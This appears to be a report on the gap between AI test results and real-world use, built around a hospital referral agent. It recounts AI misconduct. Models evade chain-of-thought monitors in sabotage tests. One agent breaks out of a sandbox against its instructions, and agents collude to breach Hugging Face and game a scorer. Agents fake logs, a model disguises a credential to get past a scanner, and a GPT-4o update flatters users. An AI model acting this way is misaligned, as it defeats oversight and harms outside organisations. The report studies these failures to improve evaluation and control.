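The gap remained on a set of health questions that tested whether adding a patient's opinion changed the model's answer. Adding the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the reasoning could miss something the answer disclosed. A hospital that wanted to know whether patients' opinions were swaying its referral agent would have to read both the reasoning and the final answers. It would learn more by also running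 each letter with and without the patient's opinion.

Astra is also much better than Sol and GPT-5.5 at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave the models ordinary exam questions with an extra instruction about the chain of thought, such as to alternate capital and small letters or to think about something else. For chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When asked to identify an official while thinking about something else, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought and then gave the right name.

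These tests measure ability, because OpenAI told the model what to do. So do the tests in which OpenAI asked Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of OpenAI's own systems without being caught. Astra was much better than Sol at evading the monitor that was given only the model's reasoning. A sensitive monitor that was also given the model's actions missed almost nothing, although OpenAI had set it up with little concern for false alarms. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. Tasks that require written reasoning should therefore still leave evidence, but Astra can do more tasks without it than earlier models could. AISI's results suggest that the tasks Astra can do without written reasoning may be about ten times as long.

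OpenAI doesn't know why control over reasoning rose so sharply. It is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the content of the chain of thought, and quite confident that Astra's architecture is not responsible. The architecture had attracted attention because Astra uses looped Transformers, which can do more computation between written words by passing activations through the same layers repeatedly. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried mainly that other companies would follow the precedent and take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

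### Interpretability as a safety test

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that research on model internals could produce something like a brain scan for AI, which would check for dangerous tendencies without relying on the model's behaviour. He set a target of 2027 for methods that reliably detect most problems. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued the same year that interpretability would not reliably find deception. Current methods leave part of a model's activations unexplained, so an examiner who finds no deception can't tell whether it is absent or in the unexplained part. Nanda recommended using interpretability as one imperfect layer of defence among several.

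Some later results support Amodei's side. AISI's probe detected a sandbagging model whose behaviour looked normal, and the Jacobian lens exposed a tendency to blackmail that had not appeared in 180 ordinary runs. The lens also takes little enough compute to use on large numbers of transcripts. Two years earlier, it was reasonable to doubt that anyone would get such results from a model people actually use.

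But a safety test also has to be trustworthy when it finds nothing, and here the evidence favours Nanda. AISI's blue team couldn't tell a correct alarm from a false one. In *AuditBench*, the white-box tools did worst on the models that were best at hiding. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at the company most committed to the goal, say that their method could miss a misaligned behaviour. The theorem about white-box access rules out a general guarantee against deliberately planted backdoors, at least for some simple training methods. Amodei's date hasn't passed, and better tools could still change this assessment.

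Astra also complicates Nanda's position, which depends on the layers compensating for one another's failures, because one of the most useful layers, the chain of thought, has become weaker. OpenAI is now investigating monitors that read activations as a possible replacement. Progress on interpretability is therefore more urgent, though today's methods are no more reliable than before.

### What a clean inspection licenses

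The formula for a clean test result also applies to a clean inspection, again assuming no false alarms. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent secretly favours one private clinic, and an audit finds no sign of it. The hospital's estimate should fall to about 3% if the audit would have caught the tendency 86.6% of the time, the best tool's success rate on the easiest group in *AuditBench*. It should fall only to about 16% if the audit would have caught it 22.2% of the time, the average on the hardest group.

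To choose between 3% and 16%, the hospital needs to know how accurate the audit is, and examining the agent more closely won't show that. The software firm could test the audit by planting the same preference in copies of the model, using several training methods, and mixing them with harmless copies that have other odd habits. Auditors who didn't know which were which would then try to identify the planted copies. By the rule of three, they would have to catch about 30 planted copies without a miss to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. They would also have to clear most of the harmless copies, because an audit that flagged every copy would also catch all the planted ones.

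If the auditors passed that test and then found nothing in the real agent, the hospital could say that a method known to catch this preference when planted had not found it in this checkpoint, on letters like these. That result might justify relying on fewer manual checks for that fault. It wouldn't rule out a different fault, or a version of the preference that arose naturally and left a fainter trace than the planted ones. The firm would also need to recheck the probes after each model update, because new training can change the activations they read.

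## Studies that compare test results with results in real use

A planted-trait audit shows what an examiner can find in an agent, but it leaves out the doctors, clerks and patients who will deal with the agent. The most direct way to learn how far test results carry over to real use is to measure both. Few studies do this, and some cited as examples measured only one.

Bengio and colleagues give two examples of the evaluation gap. In the first, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms appear only in deployment. But Ibrahim and colleagues found these errors with their own tests, so the study is better evidence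 that the usual benchmarks miss such errors. If the software firm gave the referral agent a friendlier manner, the hospital could test for the same problem before any doctor used it.

The second example is medical, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as covering more than 300,000 real interactions. In the preprint, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, Bhimani and colleagues evaluated an agent that phones patients about follow-up care, health education and administrative matters, but does not diagnose. The study involved 6,234 American nurses and doctors and over 307,000 calls. However, the chief executive of Hippocratic AI, which developed the agent, calls these "test calls" by clinicians the company hired, and counts them separately from 1.85 million calls with patients. The study is therefore a very large test, and it can't show how well a benchmark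 predicts real use, because its abstract compares successive versions of the agent with one another and gives no benchmark score.

The test is still informative. The share of calls with correct medical advice rose from about 80% for the earliest version to 99.38% for the latest, Polaris 3.0. The share with advice that could have caused severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to zero. Some of the improvement may be specific to the way clinicians make test calls, because the developer was fixing errors that clinicians had flagged, and more clinicians then tested the result. Even if all 307,000 calls had been with Polaris 3.0, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about one severe error in 100,000 calls, or 18 in another 1.85 million. The calls covered four versions, so the limit for Polaris 3.0 is higher.

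A later paper from the same developer, *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), argues that in calls with patients, unlike in a clean test, the agent has to cope with unclear speech, ask a question when it is unsure and confirm important details. The paper proposes "safe completion" as the goal, meaning that the patient understood and the task got done. This is harder to score than correct advice but closer to what a hospital wants, because a referral to the right clinic doesn't help a patient who never learns about the appointment.

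### A trial of chatbots with members of the public

Making a test more realistic can lower a model's score even when no real users are involved. Harvard Medical School described a study in which language models were excellent at diagnosing from exam-style questions but struggled with conversational notes. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

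Doctors wrote the medical scenarios. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes one in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and another in which a new mother feels constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as see a family doctor or go to hospital. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, which for most was a search engine.

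Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that when researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at identifying conditions, which people who used search engines did more than 40% of the time. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the difference in identifying conditions was statistically meaningful.

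The conversations went wrong in three ways. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and tended to give details a little at a time. The models' answers also changed a great deal with small changes in wording. Two participants told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain. One described having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised getting help immediately. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised resting in a dark room, which could have killed a real patient. The models also often mixed good and bad suggestions, and participants struggled to tell them apart, with some ignoring a correct diagnosis.

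Participants were randomly assigned to use a chatbot or to join the control group, so the comparison between the two groups is not confounded by the kind of person who chooses to use a chatbot. In ordinary use, people who ask a chatbot might be younger or more worried than people who don't, and their results might differ for that reason alone. The comparison between the models alone and the models with users is harder to interpret, because the 60-point drop in identifying conditions combines the effects of information people left out, mistakes the model then made and how people used its answers. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, which is enough to illustrate these causes but too few to estimate how much each contributed.

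The participants were also not ill. They had only a written scenario to go on, whereas someone with a real headache knows how suddenly it began. A real patient may be more persistent than a volunteer, or too frightened to describe anything clearly, so it is hard to say which way this biases the result. The trial measured decisions, not health outcomes.

The models were among the best available during the study in late 2024, but were over a year old when it was published. Mahdi argues that their medical knowledge left little room for improvement and that the problem was the interaction with users, which makes the result less dated than the models' age suggests. Still, a newer model could do much better just by asking how suddenly the headache began, and this trial can't show whether current models do.

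Part of the gap was visible when the models were tested without users. They chose the wrong action in almost 44% of cases, and the action matters more to a patient than the name of the condition. A buyer who looked only at the 94.9% score for naming conditions would have missed this failure in the same test.

Bean and colleagues also found that simulated conversations, which testers often use in place of people, did not predict the problems that arose with real participants. For the referral agent the drop would probably be smaller, since family doctors know better than the public what a referral letter should contain, but their wording still varies. The hospital could write pairs of letters about the same patient, one with "worst headache ever" and one with "terrible headache", and see whether the agent assigns them different urgency. The hospital would need real clerks to find out how often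 they override a correct choice.

### The Epic sepsis model, twice

Hospitals have used simpler prediction software for longer. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of patient-record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises an independent test of the model by Wong, Otles and colleagues in 2021. The model was much less accurate than earlier reports had suggested. It caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient who goes on to develop sepsis than to one who doesn't, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

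That study became a standard example of a product that failed outside its developer's tests, but the model's AUC was not always 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that it ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside studies.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They suggest that the first version performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so a model can score well on old records by flagging patients whose doctors have already noticed the problem.

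The second version produced the live alerts while the first ran silently on the same patients, so differences between patients can't explain the difference in performance. The second version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures matched the results in real use fairly well.

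The alerts were still mostly false. With the threshold set at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. A good AUC is compatible with this because it takes no account of how rare sepsis is. If the model catches a share *s* of sepsis cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of other patients, and a share $\pi$ of all patients develop sepsis, the share of flagged patients who have it is

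$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUC, 0.92, and a false-alarm rate of 4%. But about one in five flagged patients had sepsis, because only 1.8% of its patients in the analysis developed it. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was 0.85 and the false-alarm rate was three times as high, yet one in four flagged patients had sepsis, because 6.4% of patients developed it. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate and nothing else had changed, about half of its flagged patients would have had sepsis. So even if a product's test results hold almost exactly at a hospital, they can mislead the hospital about what share of flagged patients will have the condition.

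Alert thresholds didn't transfer between hospitals either. The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% if it had used Emory's threshold. Wong and colleagues also excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for such patients. If we count these cases as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

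The score also depends on how researchers count successes. When they score by visit, a warning counts if it comes at any time before sepsis begins, and at Oregon a quarter of the correct warnings came more than 81 hours ahead. Michigan's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75 when each prediction was scored on whether it was right about the next four hours. This second measure is closer to what a nurse needs when deciding whether to go to a patient's bed.

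The study's outcome measure has a weakness that is hard to avoid once a system is in use. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly by orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert look correct. The measure also misses patients whose sepsis nobody treated. The overall rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four sites, which suggests that the distortion was small. Because the study measured predictions, it can't show whether the alerts saved lives.

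By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 health care organisations, many of which may run several hospitals, were still using the first.

The referral agent could affect its own results in the same way. If it marks a patient as urgent, the clinic sees that patient sooner and may find a cancer within the study period. A patient wrongly sent to the routine queue may not get a diagnosis until the study is over, so the referral would look correct. The hospital could reduce this problem by first running the agent silently while clerks make the real decisions, but a silent trial would not show how clerks react to the agent.

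The hospital could then assign letters at random to the agent or to clerks to find out whether the agent does better. If clerks misdirect one urgent patient in 500 and the agent one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 23,500 urgent patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need a way to identify the misdirected patients, such as following all 47,000 for several months.

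### A danger that tests may overstate

In Bean and colleagues' trial, people couldn't extract much of the medical knowledge the models had. The same difficulty can make a model's dangerous capability less dangerous in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

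Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a laboratory trial with 153 novices to directly measure "uplift", the extra success people have with a model's help. They found no significant uplift on the trial's main endpoint. A model's success at answering written questions about laboratory work therefore seems to overstate how much it helps a beginner do the work, which takes more than knowing what to do next.

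The result doesn't rule out uplift. Suppose a trial splits 153 people evenly between working with and without a model, and 10% of those without it succeed. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model raised the success rate to about 27%. If the model doubled the rate to 20%, the trial would miss the effect more than half the time. Doubling the number of capable novices would matter a great deal for a weapon that could kill many people.

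The trial also used models from mid-2025, and there is still no comparable result for the much stronger models of 2026. It provides little evidence about people with some laboratory training, who might be held back by a lack of exactly the kind of knowledge a model can supply. The companies had said only that they could not rule out a risk, and a trial of this size could not rule it out either. But it does give a reason to doubt any estimate that uses a model's test score alone to predict how many people the model would enable.

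### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars have a much longer record of measured use, because their operators log every mile. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published comparisons in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's own researchers produced much of this evidence. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, reached a similar conclusion from liability claims.

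These comparisons count harm to people on real roads, which neither the chatbot trial nor the sepsis study did. But nobody assigns journeys at random to a driverless car or a human. Waymo chooses where its cars operate, so researchers have to find human drivers on similar roads. They also have to estimate how many minor crashes people never report. Using insurance claims avoids some of this estimation, but claims depend on who was liable. The mileage also comes from successive versions of the software, and an average over all of them may not describe the latest. The evidence is strongest for injuries, because by Kalra and Paddock's calculation, comparable evidence about deaths requires about 70 times as many miles.

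A good average can also hide a specific fault. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software, in practice by updating it, after cars had hit gates and chains. Later that year it issued another recall because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo's testing before release had caught neither fault. The second would hardly have shown up in the crash comparisons either, because a car that passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody. People had to notice the cars doing it. If the hospital counted only patients who came to harm, it could miss a fault that clerks were quietly correcting every day, so it should also count the corrections.

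## What incidents revealed about the tests that came before them

Since 2025, AI developers have published accounts of several failures that their testing missed, as Waymo's testing missed the problem with school buses. Some accounts are detailed enough to compare what went wrong with what the tests had covered. Readers can learn from each account what had been tested, what happened, how and when people noticed, and which of the five steps from a passed test to safety in use failed.

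### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

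OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it launched a new version of its model. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who talk with each new model, said this one felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and decided to launch.

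The user trial was realistic because people used the actual product as they pleased, but its measures were flawed. They included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added to the signals it used to train the update. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval. A larger trial would have shown more precisely how much people liked the model, but not whether it was good for them.

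None of the five steps quite describes this failure, because they all start from a test that marks serious errors correctly, and flattery didn't count as an error in OpenAI's tests. The hospital would make the same mistake if it judged the referral agent by how satisfied family doctors were. An agent that marked every patient as urgent would please them all until the urgent queue stopped moving.

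OpenAI's early assessment was that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. Similarly, tests of a model alone can miss problems that appear in the whole system. But OpenAI also tested the combined update before launch, so the lack of a measure of flattery seems to be the more important reason the tests missed the problem.

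### A model that did not give up

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model misbehaved in ways the existing tests had not captured, and that the company paused access.

In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it from posting outside, and then published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

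Earlier models stopped when they met the same obstacle. The tests suited models that worked for shorter periods, so their results did not carry over to actual use. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of getting round a restriction each time it tries. If it stops after three tries, it succeeds in about 3% of runs. If it makes 200 tries, it succeeds in about 87%. A short test could give both models the same reassuring score. The chance per try may also rise during a long run, because OpenAI found that its models became less able to retain their instructions.

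OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to retain instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The replays are modest evidence, because they repeated failures that OpenAI already knew about when it designed the safeguards. OpenAI also saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in the several weeks after limited access resumed, which is better evidence.

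The company published this account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its security staff found evidence that its agents had broken into another company.

### Nine weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into its live systems, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private code repositories.

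At the time, OpenAI was testing the agents with ExploitGym, the benchmark of software break-ins. It was running the benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that it never meant to release. It had switched off its cyber classifiers, as AISI did for its cyber ranges, and had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

The account in OpenAI's August technical report begins on 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get online through an internal service that supplied software packages. Within days, other agents were using that service to leave one another notes, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around then.

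On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages through the package service, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, so they shut it down and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI concedes that the leaders of incident response did not yet know of the message board or grasp its importance. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

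Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the incident to its agents only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about their activity inside its network. It found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in.

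OpenAI hadn't cleared the research model for release, but its claim that it could test the model safely proved wrong. The company had designed its controls around the threat as it then understood it, and they became inadequate for newer models. Evidence that the test environment was safe for one version therefore didn't apply to later ones. Evidence about the model alone also didn't apply to the whole system, because the danger came from many agents working together.

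In their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They think a single agent of similar ability would probably not have managed some of what the group achieved, even if it had run for a very long time.

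Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. The runs were therefore far from independent, and the share of lone agents willing to attack would have poorly predicted how many took part. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. That is a good reason not to treat the breach as a forecast of what ChatGPT will do, but a reduction measured on agents working separately might not hold for agents that can recruit one another.

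### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. An estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and looking for a solution would be of little use to an agent given one of those tasks. The disagreement matters for prevention because better protection for the solutions would leave these agents with the same reason to cheat, while removing the impossible tasks might take that reason away.

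OpenAI at first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. They went back twice, for six days in all, and significantly expanded and revised their report as a result of each return. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, and nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators took no payment.

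They could not run the research model themselves and had to ask for data instead of retrieving it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run the model either. To check whether they had enough data, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their roughly 1,300 transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

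Reading the transcripts was harder, because many were millions of tokens long. The investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Sol made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had lied to them. In at least 96 transcripts, the attacking agents had also faked records of what a command had done, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment.

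Their agreement with OpenAI excluded any review of how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked or how well the company had investigated. Only OpenAI has therefore given a public account of the May warnings and the decision on 27 June. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

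### Three breaches found in old transcripts

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest of the six dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. The break-ins affected three organisations. Anthropic initially reached two of them, and neither had noticed.

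The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that builds and runs cyber evaluations. Claude was told it had no internet connection, but it had a real one because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

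Anthropic thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That explanation fits the start of every run, when the models had good reason to think everything they encountered was part of the exercise, but it fits their later behaviour less well. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but did not stop. Mythos 5 considered that it might be attacking the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. A newer research model did stop when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic finds this encouraging, but cautions that the three incidents were different, so they are not a controlled comparison of the models.

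The step from model to system failed again. Anthropic was measuring what Claude could do in an exercise that was meant to be isolated from the internet, and neither company had checked the isolation carefully enough. In July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website that happened to share a fictional target's name, again because of an unintended internet connection. When several developers use the same outside tester, one configuration mistake can affect them all.

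### When the test does the damage

How long each failure lasted depended heavily on whether anyone was in a position to see it.

| Incident | Earliest start | When the organisation running the model noticed | How it noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | User feedback and internal signals |
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | An alert about other activity, then matching credentials |
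| Anthropic's three breaches | April 2026 | 24 July | A search of old transcripts |
| AISI's runs on two cyber ranges | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | Unusual data transfers |

Millions of people were using the flattering model, and its behaviour was obvious. Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed for about three months because they happened inside a test, where people expect a model to attack things, and nobody was reading the logs as they came in.

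All but the first of these incidents happened during tests, and the tests created some of the danger. The testers had told the models to break into something, often given them a long time to do it, and switched off the filters that protect the public. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. OpenAI ran its production review system on some of the attack transcripts and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. If both companies are right, these models were more dangerous during the tests than when customers used them.

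However, OpenAI's check applied the review system to recordings of agents that had not been subject to it, so it could not show how a live agent might react to being blocked. When a scanner stopped the long-running model from using a credential, for example, the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner.

Testers have to turn the filters off to find out what a model can do at its best, but they can still read the logs. A monitor that can stop a run when the agent leaves the exercise hardly affects the capability score, because nothing outside the exercise should count towards it. AISI contained its agents within about an hour of noticing them. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring and a careful check of every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal its problem sooner.

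The hospital's software supplier could do similar damage on a smaller scale. Suppose it asks the agent to find every possible way to free an urgent slot, using what the supplier believes is a copy of the booking system. If the agent is actually connected to the live system, it may cancel real patients' appointments, and the clinics may assume the patients cancelled.

### Would earlier outside access have caught the breach?

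A test of the finished product could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, and the behaviour first appeared during training. OpenAI says it trained the research agents during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. If using the board or the internet helped agents complete training tasks, training may have reinforced that use, but this was one of the questions the outside investigators had agreed not to examine.

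Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine the training process as well as the finished model. It appeared on 5 July, the day OpenAI took its compromised package service offline. Apollo was thinking of a different danger, a model that pursues ambitious goals of its own and conceals them from its developer. Such a model escapes detection if it never visibly misbehaves while the developer is watching and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do otherwise. Training might produce such a model gradually, in which case an earlier checkpoint might reveal intentions that the final one hides. An examiner who saw only the final checkpoint would miss that evidence. Apollo is very uncertain about this but considers it likely.

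The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not hiding in this sense. Their written reasoning discussed the cheating openly, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' plans to tamper with transcripts were aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. The breach therefore does not confirm Apollo's argument about concealment, but it does provide a case for trying out the three kinds of access Apollo proposes.

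Testing intermediate checkpoints would probably have missed the problem, because the behaviour depended on impossible tasks, a shared package service and many agents running at once. An evaluator's own tests would be unlikely to include all three.

Reading the training records had a better chance of revealing this behaviour, since the notes that agents left one another in May were in plain language. But an evaluator would still have had to find them. If one training run in 10,000 contained such a note, a random sample would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of including one. An automated search could cover far more runs, but somebody would have to think of searching for messages between agents. OpenAI says that hindsight made its later searches of millions of runs better at finding this behaviour.

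Apollo's remaining proposal, a review of how the developer responded to warnings, looks the most promising. By the end of June, OpenAI's records contained the internal team's observations from May and the decision to let the ExploitGym run continue. A reviewer who saw both together would have had good reason to object. But OpenAI's own staff already had this information, and it did not reach the people who could have acted on it. An outside reviewer would have needed access to the records within days and a senior person who was obliged to listen. Cyber tests resumed only two days after responders discovered that agents controlled the package service, so a reviewer who reported every three months would almost certainly have been too late.

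Outside reviewers can find weaknesses before they cause harm. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic's breaches still began the following month, but they happened in Irregular's environment, whereas METR had been examining Anthropic's internal monitoring. Earlier access to OpenAI would also have helped only if it had covered the right records. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside groups, including METR and Apollo, access to its internal models and systems, and METR's work will include a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring.

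### Incidents without a denominator

An incident shows that something can happen, but not how often, because estimating a rate requires a count of the times when nothing went wrong. Of the developers' accounts discussed here, only Anthropic's includes such a count. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this figure is hard to use because the total covers every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and Anthropic doesn't say how many had a live connection by mistake. If 1,000 did, their rate would be about one in 167. Four of the six runs also resulted from the same unlucky choice of company name.

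Warnings are also hard to interpret without knowing how often similar ones were false alarms. OpenAI now thinks it should have paid more attention to the testers who said the GPT-4o update felt slightly off. To know how much attention such remarks deserve, it would have to know how often testers had said similar things about updates that turned out fine. The same is true of the alert on 27 June. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to break into software, so suspicious network activity during a run may be ordinary. If responders see 100 such alerts for each one that precedes a breach, the 27 June alert may have looked much like the others, and stopping the run every time would mostly interrupt harmless work.

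The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because an incident becomes public only if someone notices it and someone discloses it. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A developer that never searched would appear to have a better history than one that did. ITPro describes a wave of further admissions after the breach, including the hacking of an Australian government website. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The 80 may vary greatly in seriousness, but if the allegation is even roughly right, the detailed public accounts cover a small and probably unrepresentative share of what happened.

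Knowing the outcome makes it hard to judge how people responded to the early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, though it adds that this is clear with hindsight. Both descriptions are fair, but the May events look like the start of a sequence mainly because we now know what followed. One of the outside investigators, who works on exactly this kind of risk, titled her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If the attack surprised her, the signs were probably less obvious to the staff on call in June than they are to anyone reading the timeline now.

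## Monitoring, changing and withdrawing systems after release

People are more likely to act on a warning sign if somebody has decided beforehand what counts as one and who has to respond. Lifecycle governance consists largely of such decisions. In practice it is a loop. An organisation releases a system in stages, monitors it, reviews incidents, corrects faults and tests again, and it goes back to an earlier version or withdraws the system if necessary. For the referral agent, the loop would look like this:

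| Stage | What it can reveal that tests before release could not | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staged release | How the agent handles the letters that actually arrive | The hospital, which decides whether to send it more |
| Logging and monitoring | Changes in the letters, the agent or the clerks' habits | Reviewers who can hold a booking |
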